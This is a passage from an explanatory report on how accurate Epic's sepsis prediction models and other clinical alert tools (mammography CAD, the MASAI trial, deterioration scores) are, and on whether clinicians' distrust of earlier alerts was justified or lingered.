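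Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Alerts had in fact increased around that time, but the researchers didn't measure whether they had become less accurate. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have deserved attention. But even correct alerts are disruptive when staff are stretched, and the usual response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection, while COVID-19 is viral.

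The nurses complained 14 months before the Michigan validation appeared in print. Hospitals had adopted the product largely on the vendor's word, and the nurses' wariness worked as an early warning because they reported the problem and the hospital acted on it. If they had only dismissed the alerts one by one, managers could have gone on believing that the system was protecting patients.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often staff ignored v1's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives a low rate of acknowledgment at one health system, but it cites a study that did not evaluate the sepsis model. That study, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), compared six scores for predicting general deterioration. For clinical alert systems more broadly, *Human–machine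 teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that users typically respond to 6% to 45% of alerts.

The reasons staff give for distrust are better documented. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare workers' views, lists frequent false alarms, alert fatigue, low precision and a lack of transparency among the reasons some professionals gave for not trusting electronic sepsis warnings. The first three complaints would have accurately described v1 at Michigan. But staff in the reviewed studies valued predictions when a patient's condition was hard to assess or when the alert came with a specific action to take, so their distrust was at least partly selective.

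### Epic's defense

Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but attending physicians and nurses should have a higher one with fewer false alarms. It also said that each hospital has to adjust the threshold before using the model.

Part of this is right. A team whose main job is to assess patients who may be deteriorating gives up less by answering an alert than a nurse in the middle of a medication round, so C is lower for the team and a lower PPV is acceptable. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and changing the threshold can't improve an AUROC of 0.63. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. A study covered by EHRIntelligence found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but led to an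 unacceptable number of missed cases and later detection.

The two sides were also measuring different things. In Michigan Medicine's announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides disagree about the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic's higher figure could therefore be accurate but of little use to a nurse, who needs to know before treatment starts which patients will get worse.

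Epic's better argument is that many hospitals without v1 relied on cruder rules, such as SIRS, which looks for signs of inflammation like fever and a fast pulse. Barey told Siwicki that in Epic's analysis, v1 found about 10% more patients with sepsis than SIRS did and raised alerts for 27% fewer patients. She added that UCHealth in Colorado had 19% fewer alerts with v1 than with another rule-based score. If these figures are right, a hospital could have been better off replacing its old alerts with v1, though ignoring both might have been better still. However, the figures come from the vendor, and a drop in alerts doesn't show that patients got better care.

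The model may also have worked better elsewhere. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers from the University of Michigan, Oregon Health and Sciences University and Washington University found it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations. That range exaggerates the differences between hospitals, because the figure also depends on which scores are counted. Kamran and colleagues showed that this choice can move it from 0.47 to 0.87 at a single hospital. Still, a nurse at a hospital with younger, healthier patients couldn't assume that Michigan's results applied there.

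### The trial in which the alerts helped

The strongest evidence for v1 comes from MetroHealth, where researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to care with visible or silenced alerts. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis included 598 patients, 285 with visible alerts and 313 with silenced alerts. According to Barey, patients with sepsis in the visible-alert group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer.

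Random assignment makes this trial much better evidence than Epic's other claims, such as a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which the company cited as an association. But the trial was small and took place at one facility. Barey said it ended early because the new way of working was so effective. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the results look better.

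The trial also tested how the hospital used the model. MetroHealth first checked v1's accuracy, then sent unobtrusive alerts to physicians and pharmacists who had an agreed response to them. This may explain how the model could speed up treatment even though it rarely spots sepsis before doctors do. An alert that arrives after a doctor suspects sepsis doesn't help with the diagnosis, but it can prompt a pharmacist to get the antibiotics ready.

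A study in another emergency department suggests that time could have been saved between ordering antibiotics and giving them. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports that, among 21 patients with confirmed sepsis, the median order came five minutes before the score reached 6, and the median patient received the drugs 38.5 minutes after it. Doctors there had usually decided on treatment without the model's help. According to the headline, v1 did not shorten the wait for antibiotics at that hospital.

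Neither result is typical enough to settle the question. A US government review, AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, found that tools for predicting and recognizing sepsis in adults had not been shown to improve care processes, length of stay or mortality, although it rated the evidence as low in strength or insufficient. Most hospitals that switched on v1 therefore had no good evidence that responding to its alerts helped patients. It was reasonable for a busy ward nurse with no agreed next step to dismiss them, but it would have been disuse for a pharmacist at MetroHealth to do so, because responding promptly to the same alerts there led to earlier treatment.

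## Did better sepsis models win clinicians back?

Epic's second sepsis model is more accurate than its first, although most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. It is much less clear whether staff have responded to the improvement. The best evidence that clinicians can accept a sepsis alert after a bad one comes from Johns Hopkins, which replaced the whole alert system, not just the model.

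### Version 2 against version 1

Version 2 (v2) adds together the results of many small decision trees instead of using fixed weights, as version 1 (v1) did. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested v2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Each system had retrained v2 locally and was using it to trigger live alerts, while v1 kept running in the background. Both versions scored the same patients and were judged by the same definition of sepsis, so the comparison is much fairer than one between Epic's own figures for the two versions.

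For each site, the researchers chose the cut-off score at which v2 flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis before they met the definition.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV per patient | Alerts checked per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
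| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

At the same sensitivity, v1 had a PPV of 7% to 14% and an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. V2 did better at every site and every cut-off.

If a true alert is worth six checks, checking is worthwhile only when the PPV is above the C/B threshold of 16.7%. Staff at all four systems would then have been right to ignore v1. With v2, checking 100 flagged patients would bring a net gain of 20C at MetroHealth, 50C at Emory and 56C in Oregon, but a net loss of 22C at Michigan. A nurse who rightly ignored Epic's alerts at Michigan would be wrong to keep ignoring them after moving to Oregon, although both hospitals used the same product.

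A v2 alert is also a much better sign of sepsis than a v1 alert was. In the 2021 study at Michigan, patients v1 flagged were less than twice as likely as the average patient to have sepsis. With v2, flagged patients were about three times as likely at Michigan and 11 times as likely at MetroHealth.

The most damaging finding about v1 was that its AUROC fell to 0.47 when researchers counted only the scores from before doctors acted. V2 mostly avoids this problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, v2's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning ahead of that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. These figures suggest that v2 can give doctors new information, but they don't show how many flagged patients doctors would otherwise have treated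 late.

### Why the figures may flatter version 2

V2 can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan. If v2 flagged 60% of the rest, it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Some patients may also have counted as true cases because v2 had flagged them. Sepsis-3 depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

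Another reason for caution is that the study included people who went home from the emergency department, and they are relatively easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of v2 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, shows how much including them can matter. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Ward nurses mostly care for patients ill enough to be admitted, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

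The PPV also depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases had a PPV of 11%. Under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis, which is meant to be more specific, the PPV was about 6%.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the cut-off can trigger many alerts. This is why the table can show both a PPV of 25% and 22 alerts per case at Emory. The PPV is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis at any point in the stay. For the alert count, each high score is a separate alert, which is correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours.

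*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The hospitals ran v2 without retraining it or showing its scores to staff. It had a PPV of 14.5% and an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by patient. The researchers then judged it by prediction. Every hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. By this method, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC was 0.62.

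The 4% figure is consistent with the four-system study, where PPV per prediction was 2% to 5% over the next four or 12 hours. The per-patient method favors the model. For a patient with sepsis, the Tufts analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms, while a patient without sepsis could count against the model at any point in the stay. But counting every prediction can be too harsh, because an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false even if it leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

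The number of checks a nurse makes to find one case of sepsis depends on how the hospital delivers the alerts. If it adds each flagged patient once to a watch list, she will find a case for every four to eight patients she checks. If a new alert appears whenever the score is high, she may answer 21 to 35 alerts for each one that identifies a patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Even if these alerts were independent, a nurse who answered 20 of them would have a 38% to 56% chance of seeing no such case, and she could then easily conclude that nothing had improved.

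Hospitals can make alerts less tiresome by silencing further ones for several hours after the first, but they may lose some of the warnings that made v2 worth having. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. They still recommend silencing. At Tufts, however, the same measure lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that looks false, and silencing can then block the later one that would have come in time.

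### An old average and a new model

Readers could easily mistake a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's models for evidence about v2. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined outside tests of several Epic models and reported an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had claimed. But all three sepsis studies tested v1. The researchers searched for work published up to August 2025, when they could find only one outside test of v2. A hospital that rejected v2 because of this average would be judging it by v1's performance.

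The individual results for v1 also varied, from 0.54 to 0.72, and Patel and colleagues warn that the average won't describe its performance across different sites.

Wong and colleagues say that v2's overall performance was generally lower than the published figures for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, and TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, but higher than that of more widely used scores such as SIRS. These comparisons are across different hospitals and patients, so the ranking is rough.

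### How staff at Johns Hopkins responded

TREWS provides much better evidence about staff behavior. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, compared with the usual 6% to 45% for clinical alerts. The 89% measures attention rather than agreement, because an evaluation could mean confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it until more information arrived. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

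That 38% isn't directly comparable with v2's PPV, because it records what clinicians decided after seeing the alert. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, an article for the American Medical Association, Smith reports that TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers identified afterward, or about 8,000. If each alert concerned a different patient, about 25% were correct by the researchers' criteria. That is similar to v2's PPV at Emory and in Oregon, although TREWS caught a larger share of the cases. Clinicians confirmed about 10,700 alerts, so they either accepted some that the researchers' criteria would reject or recognized cases that those criteria missed.

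Smith also reports that patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than other patients with sepsis. The researchers adjusted for how the patients presented and how ill they were but did not assign alerts at random. A doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely to both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, so the difference could partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. This finding is weaker evidence of benefit than MetroHealth's randomized trial of v1, even though TREWS is probably the better tool.

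### Did the old distrust carry over?

One of the hospitals that adopted TREWS had previously used a rule-based alert that combined the SIRS criteria with a sign of organ dysfunction. Between October 2018 and April 2019, researchers interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses there. All 20 preferred TREWS to the old alert, which they remembered as imprecise and repetitive. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting them to reorder a lactate test, even after a colleague had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

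Clinicians came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through colleagues' and department heads' opinions and studies of its accuracy, rather than by understanding how it worked. Most couldn't explain how its logic differed from that of the old alert, and some wrongly believed that it also just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. If people automatically transferred their distrust to anything that seemed to work the same way, these clinicians would have been wary of TREWS.

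The hospital had also changed a lot besides the model. It turned off the old alert and tried TREWS in the emergency department for several months before extending it to the wards. The development team met clinicians, answered their questions and adjusted the system in response to their feedback. At the clinicians' request, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that doctors could see why the patient might have sepsis. This delay probably made the alerts more credible, but it may also have made each one less useful by giving staff more time to spot the illness unaided.

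The interviews can't show how common lasting distrust was. Everyone interviewed had used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to talk about it, so the people most opposed to it may have been left out. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Bayesian Health, the company that helped develop TREWS. Nobody had measured the same clinicians' trust before the change. Still, 20 people had put up with a bad sepsis alert and preferred its replacement, which is good evidence that such distrust doesn't have to last.

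Doctors still said they would follow their own judgment when they disagreed with TREWS, and several worried that colleagues would rely on it and stop assessing patients for themselves. When the researchers asked what would persuade doctors to act before symptoms appeared, their suggestions included evidence from a clinical trial and seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. Waiting for such a case could harm patients, but a hospital could instead tell doctors what happened to patients whose alerts they had dismissed.

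The University of Pennsylvania's health system also replaced one sepsis warning system with another, with less success. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which clinicians there thought the alerts had little clinical relevance and were unlikely to change how they treated patients. One of those studies concerned a system based on machine learning, so newer technology alone did not persuade clinicians. Each alert also required the team to meet quickly to discuss the patient, which made it more burdensome. The clinicians' lukewarm response could have been distrust left over from the first system or a fair judgment of the second. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the two systems' accuracy.

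When Silvestri and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians between September 2020 and March 2021, they heard mostly unfavorable accounts of the old alerts, which people remembered as frequent, inaccurate and disruptive. The clinicians still wanted a sepsis alert, provided it was accurate, unobtrusive and led to a clear next step. One nurse thought an earlier alert had helped to identify slight trends that nurses might have overlooked. Another said that nurses had kept notifying doctors and pressing for blood cultures after the hospital stopped using the alert, so if she was right, they had kept a useful habit it had taught them.

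Trainee doctors surveyed at Penn State's medical center showed the same mix of dislike and openness. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) asked them about a rule-based alert that popped up whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 trainees who knew about the alert, 78% found it unhelpful. Among the 67 who were unhappy with the alert or its accompanying treatment guide, 88% supported turning the alert off temporarily, but only 31% wanted to remove both tools permanently. Of all 92 respondents, 54% agreed that a well-designed sepsis tool could improve care.

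Only 14% of the invited trainees responded, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to do so. The survey dates from March 2022, although it was published in 2026, and the alert didn't use AI. The results show that some people can reject one sepsis alert without rejecting sepsis alerts in general. But the respondents were imagining a better tool, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would respond to a real one when it interrupted them.

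### Designing an alert for people who had stopped listening

Past failures can also change what a hospital builds next. At Intermountain Medical Center in Utah, a rule-based alert failed after its designers overestimated its accuracy. The hospital then asked triage nurses to screen patients for sepsis, but the first version of this screening produced so many false positives that clinicians lost interest. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes how the next team tried to avoid a third failure.

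The team asked clinicians to set the targets. The clinicians wanted the new model to catch 80% of sepsis cases with fewer than 15 false alerts a day. One cut-off met both targets, catching 80% with about 12 false alerts a day. To avoid alert fatigue, the team chose a stricter cut-off that caught 76% with fewer than ten.

There were 352 cases over the 15 months of the study, and the looser cut-off would have flagged about 13 more of them. It would also have produced more than 1,000 extra false alerts, or roughly 80 for each additional case. Under the C/B rule, the extra alerts would have been worth answering only if B was more than about 80 times C. Choosing the stricter cut-off was therefore defensible even for staff with no history of bad alerts. If the extra alerts had led clinicians to ignore the rest as well, the hospital could have lost far more than 13 warnings.

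Clinicians also tended to reject alerts based only on vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, and wanted to see an abnormal white blood cell count. The team moved the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival so that more blood results would be ready. Accuracy hardly changed, but Brown and colleagues say clinicians' trust improved substantially. This is the team's impression, since they didn't measure trust. It fits what happened with TREWS, where clinicians also wanted alerts they could check against the patient.

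The new model had a PPV of 5.8%, lower than v1's at Michigan. That figure somewhat understates its performance, because the researchers counted only sepsis cases severe enough for intensive care. Its alerts could still be worth answering, because it flagged 100 patients with sepsis whom the triage nurses' screening had missed, and missed 22 whom the nurses had identified.

### A missed chance to measure leftover distrust

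The switch from v1 to v2 was close to the experiment needed to settle how long distrust lasts. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues replaced the model that triggered the alerts and left the rest of the sepsis workflow unchanged. Unlike the clinicians at Johns Hopkins, staff didn't get a new product with a new interface. If they had responded to v2 as they had to v1, despite v2's better PPV, their opinion of v1 would have been a likely reason.

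But Wong and colleagues studied the model's accuracy and don't report how staff responded to the alerts or whether fewer patients died. We can infer little about staff behavior from the stable sepsis rates, since staff could have treated patients sooner without diagnosing more of them, or could have ignored the alerts altogether.

Hospital records could help answer the question. Hospitals could compare how often staff acted on v1's alerts in the months before the switch with how often they acted on v2's in the months after. A gradual rise would suggest that staff were learning from experience. Hospitals could also compare nurses who had used v1 with equally experienced nurses who joined after v1 was replaced and had not used it elsewhere. If both groups worked on the same wards and answered the same kinds of alerts, a lower response rate among the nurses who had used v1 would suggest leftover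 distrust.

This would show that old experience made people respond less, but not that they were wrong to. At Michigan, where v2's PPV was 13%, many of the ignored alerts might not have been worth checking.

### Hospitals that kept version 1

Some nurses may have distrusted Epic's alerts for too long, but many hospitals kept relying on the older model, v1. Epic told the researchers at Mass General Brigham that 125 healthcare organizations were using v1 and 78 were using v2 in May 2025. By August, three years after Epic released v2, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had it, but more than 100 organizations still had v1, according to Wong and colleagues.

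If a nurse at one of these organizations ignored the alerts, her opinion of the tool wasn't outdated, because her hospital hadn't replaced it. She may not have known which version it used. If she knew only that the alerts came from Epic's sepsis model, there was a slightly better than even chance that they came from v1, based on the number of organizations using each version. Hospitals could remove this uncertainty by telling staff which version is running and how it has performed locally.

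Keeping v1 wasn't necessarily misuse. Its AUROC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems, and in MetroHealth's trial its alerts sped up treatment when pharmacists and doctors had agreed how to respond. Switching also takes work, because Epic recommends retraining v2 on at least 35,000 encounters, which could take a small hospital years to collect. Without retraining, v2's advantage may be smaller. Its PPV at Tufts was 14.5%, about the same as v1's best result in the four-system study, although the two figures come from different patients. But a hospital that has checked neither version can't know whether it has good reason to rely on v1.

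### How a hospital can decide

A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know about a new version by running it silently before asking anyone to trust it. Mass General Brigham trained v2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored 198,494 new encounters at the system's nine hospitals without clinicians seeing the results. Because the scores couldn't influence treatment, alerts couldn't prompt diagnoses that would then make the model look accurate.

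The hospital could use the results to compare cut-offs before anyone had to answer an alert. The looser cut-off, which caught 82% of the sepsis cases, would have flagged about 42,000 encounters over those five and a half months. A stricter one that caught 60% had a PPV of 20% and would have flagged about 17,500. The looser cut-off would have found about 1,300 more cases by flagging 24,600 more encounters, or 19 for each extra case. Managers and nurses could use that figure to decide together whether the extra checks were worth the time.

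Such tests have to be local because the same score means different things at different hospitals. Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for the first evaluation at Tufts. In the four-system study, the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Compared with those cut-offs, 25 would have missed many more cases at Michigan and raised many more alerts at Emory.

A hospital that already uses v1 can keep its alerts on while v2 runs silently, then compare the two on the same patients. The comparison needs enough sepsis cases to be informative. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. With about 1,000, which the three Tufts hospitals had in 11 weeks, the margin shrinks to about three points. Patel and colleagues also recommend monitoring a model after it goes live, since its accuracy can shift as the patients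 or their treatment change.

A hospital can't learn from silent running whether staff will answer the alerts or whether patients will benefit if they do. To find out, it has to show the alerts to staff. It could repeat MetroHealth's randomized trial with v2 and also record which alerts staff dismissed.

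## What happened with other alert tools in medicine and aviation?

Radiologists had good reason to distrust early mammography software, and ignoring it would probably have done no harm. Air traffic controllers responded to real conflicts just as well at facilities where more of the alerts were false. The harm from distrusting hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse depends on the product. A score that nurses can work out by hand performed better than two commercial AI scores but worse than a third. The main studies of these tools didn't follow the same people from a bad version to a better one, so they provide better evidence of the harm lasting distrust could do than of how often it occurs.

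### Early mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and marks areas that might be cancer. Radiologists generally read the image first, then review the marks and make a final assessment, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998 after promising results on sets of test images.

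Results in ordinary practice were worse. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 facilities in three US states adopted the same CAD product. Their radiologists then recalled women for more tests after 13.2% of mammograms, up from 10.1%, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. But the number of cancers they found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity appeared to rise from 80% to 84%, but these facilities screened only 156 women with cancer after adopting the software, too few to rule out chance.

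In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 to test whether inexperienced users or film images could explain CAD's poor results. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. A radiologist who was still wary of CAD in 2009 because of a bad experience in 2002 was therefore right, even though the software and the images had changed.

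CAD may even have led radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 who read some mammograms with it and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software hadn't marked it. Relying on the absence of a mark is misuse, which a radiologist who ignored CAD would have avoided.

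The number of false marks alone didn't justify ignoring the software. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and Lehman and colleagues calculate that radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. At five seconds per mark, that is about three to six hours of work per cancer, which many screening programs would consider worthwhile. The stronger objection was that CAD didn't find these extra cancers in practice.

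CAD may have been more useful as a substitute for a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on an English trial with 31,057 women and concludes that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two without it. This is consistent with the American results, because software can be about as useful as a second reader without improving on what the first reader achieves alone.

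### Why CAD spread anyway

Any distrust radiologists had of CAD didn't stop it from spreading. They used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. After Lehman's study, the physician Joshua Fenton wrote a commentary that appeared in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. By then, CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

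A facility can collect the payment whether or not its radiologists heed the marks, so its use of CAD is weak evidence that they trust it. Evidence on whether they heed the marks is mixed. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that readers were more likely to recall women whose images had marks, including women without cancer. But the software may have marked the same features that readers found suspicious on their own. Lehman and colleagues cite a large study of digital mammograms in which the marks didn't influence radiologists overall.

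### The Swedish trial of newer AI

Newer software has done much better in a different role. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read it only if the score was 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to standard reading.

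The most important outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

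| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although the university promises fewer missed cancers in its headline. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of less than 20%, so the AI passed their test, but the result doesn't prove that it prevents interval cancers.

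The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so it rises even if the additional cancers would never have caused harm. About two-thirds of the increase would have occurred even if the rate of interval cancers had stayed the same. The expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

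We can't tell from MASAI how much better the new software reads images than the old, because its AI was a different product from the one at the seven American facilities and replaced many second readings, whereas the American software added marks to a single reading. MASAI also used version 1.7 of its AI, which is no longer the newest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1, which improved mainly on the cancers that radiologists were already finding. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before.

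If MASAI's results hold elsewhere, a program that screens 100,000 women without this AI will find about 140 fewer cancers at screening. It may also have about 21 more interval cancers, though that difference is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Some delay was reasonable while the evidence was coming in, but it is harder to justify after the final results.

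### Did bad experiences with CAD slow the new software?

There seems to be no direct evidence that experience with CAD slowed the uptake of newer AI, though radiologists who had dismissed thousands of useless marks might well be wary of anything similar.

The closest study is an experiment with 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran and the rest from Europe. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked them to rate 15 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. A senior radiologist involved in the study had told the researchers that many colleagues had bad experiences with CAD and might be prejudiced against AI, so they compared participants with more and less experience with CAD or AI. The two groups' average errors were almost identical, at 0.06 and 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

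This is weak evidence that old experiences don't matter. The average appears to count ratings that were too high as positive and ratings that were too low as negative, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers also grouped old CAD with newer AI, and 71% of the participants had used neither. The experiment offers only slight evidence about willingness to use the tool. Participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestions, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms, so few of them were refusing to look.

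Any distrust the participants had did little to protect them from the AI's mistakes. They rated 78% of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Watching a video about AI's weaknesses beforehand made no significant difference to their errors.

Some radiologists distinguish between products instead of judging AI as a whole. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would largely trust AI's assessments, 18 were unsure and four would have little trust in them. One of the more trusting radiologists added that only a few systems were good enough. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025), radiologists in Singapore had most confidence in systems that had been tested on local patients.

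Many Swedish regions have started using AI to read mammograms, according to Lund University. The United States would be a better place to look for distrust left over from computer-aided detection (CAD), because 83% of the screening mammograms that Lehman's team tracked there in 2012 were digital images read with CAD.

### Six scores on the same patients

Hospitals also use scores to identify ward patients who are becoming dangerously ill from any cause, not just sepsis. Edelson and colleagues compared six of these scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health campuses between 2019 and 2023. A warning counted as correct if, within 24 hours, the patient died on the ward or went from there to intensive care.

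Three of the scores are simple enough for a nurse to calculate without a computer, by adding up points for abnormal vital signs. These are the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its revised version, NEWS2, and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The others are commercial AI products: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, from the company that makes the sepsis models.

To compare the scores fairly, the researchers chose two cut-offs for each. The lower one caught about half of the cases, and the higher one produced about the same false alarm rate for every score.

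| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV at lower cut-off | PPV at higher cut-off | Median warning at higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Simple | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Simple | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
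| MEWS | Simple | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

The median warning time counts each missed case as zero hours. The Rothman Index has a median of zero at the higher cut-off because it missed more than half of the patients who deteriorated. NEWS and the Rothman Index have nearly the same AUROC, but more of NEWS's warnings were correct at both cut-offs. NEWS has a clearer advantage over the Epic index, which at the lower cut-off flagged 6,170 more patients than NEWS but caught 370 fewer of those who deteriorated.

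A nurse at Yale who ignored the Epic index and used NEWS would therefore have made a good choice. But she would have been wrong to conclude that AI can't predict deterioration, because eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS at the lower cut-off and missed only 66 more cases. If a true warning is worth six checks, warnings at the higher cut-off are worth answering from eCART or NEWS but not from the Epic index. Distrust should therefore apply to specific products rather than to AI in general.

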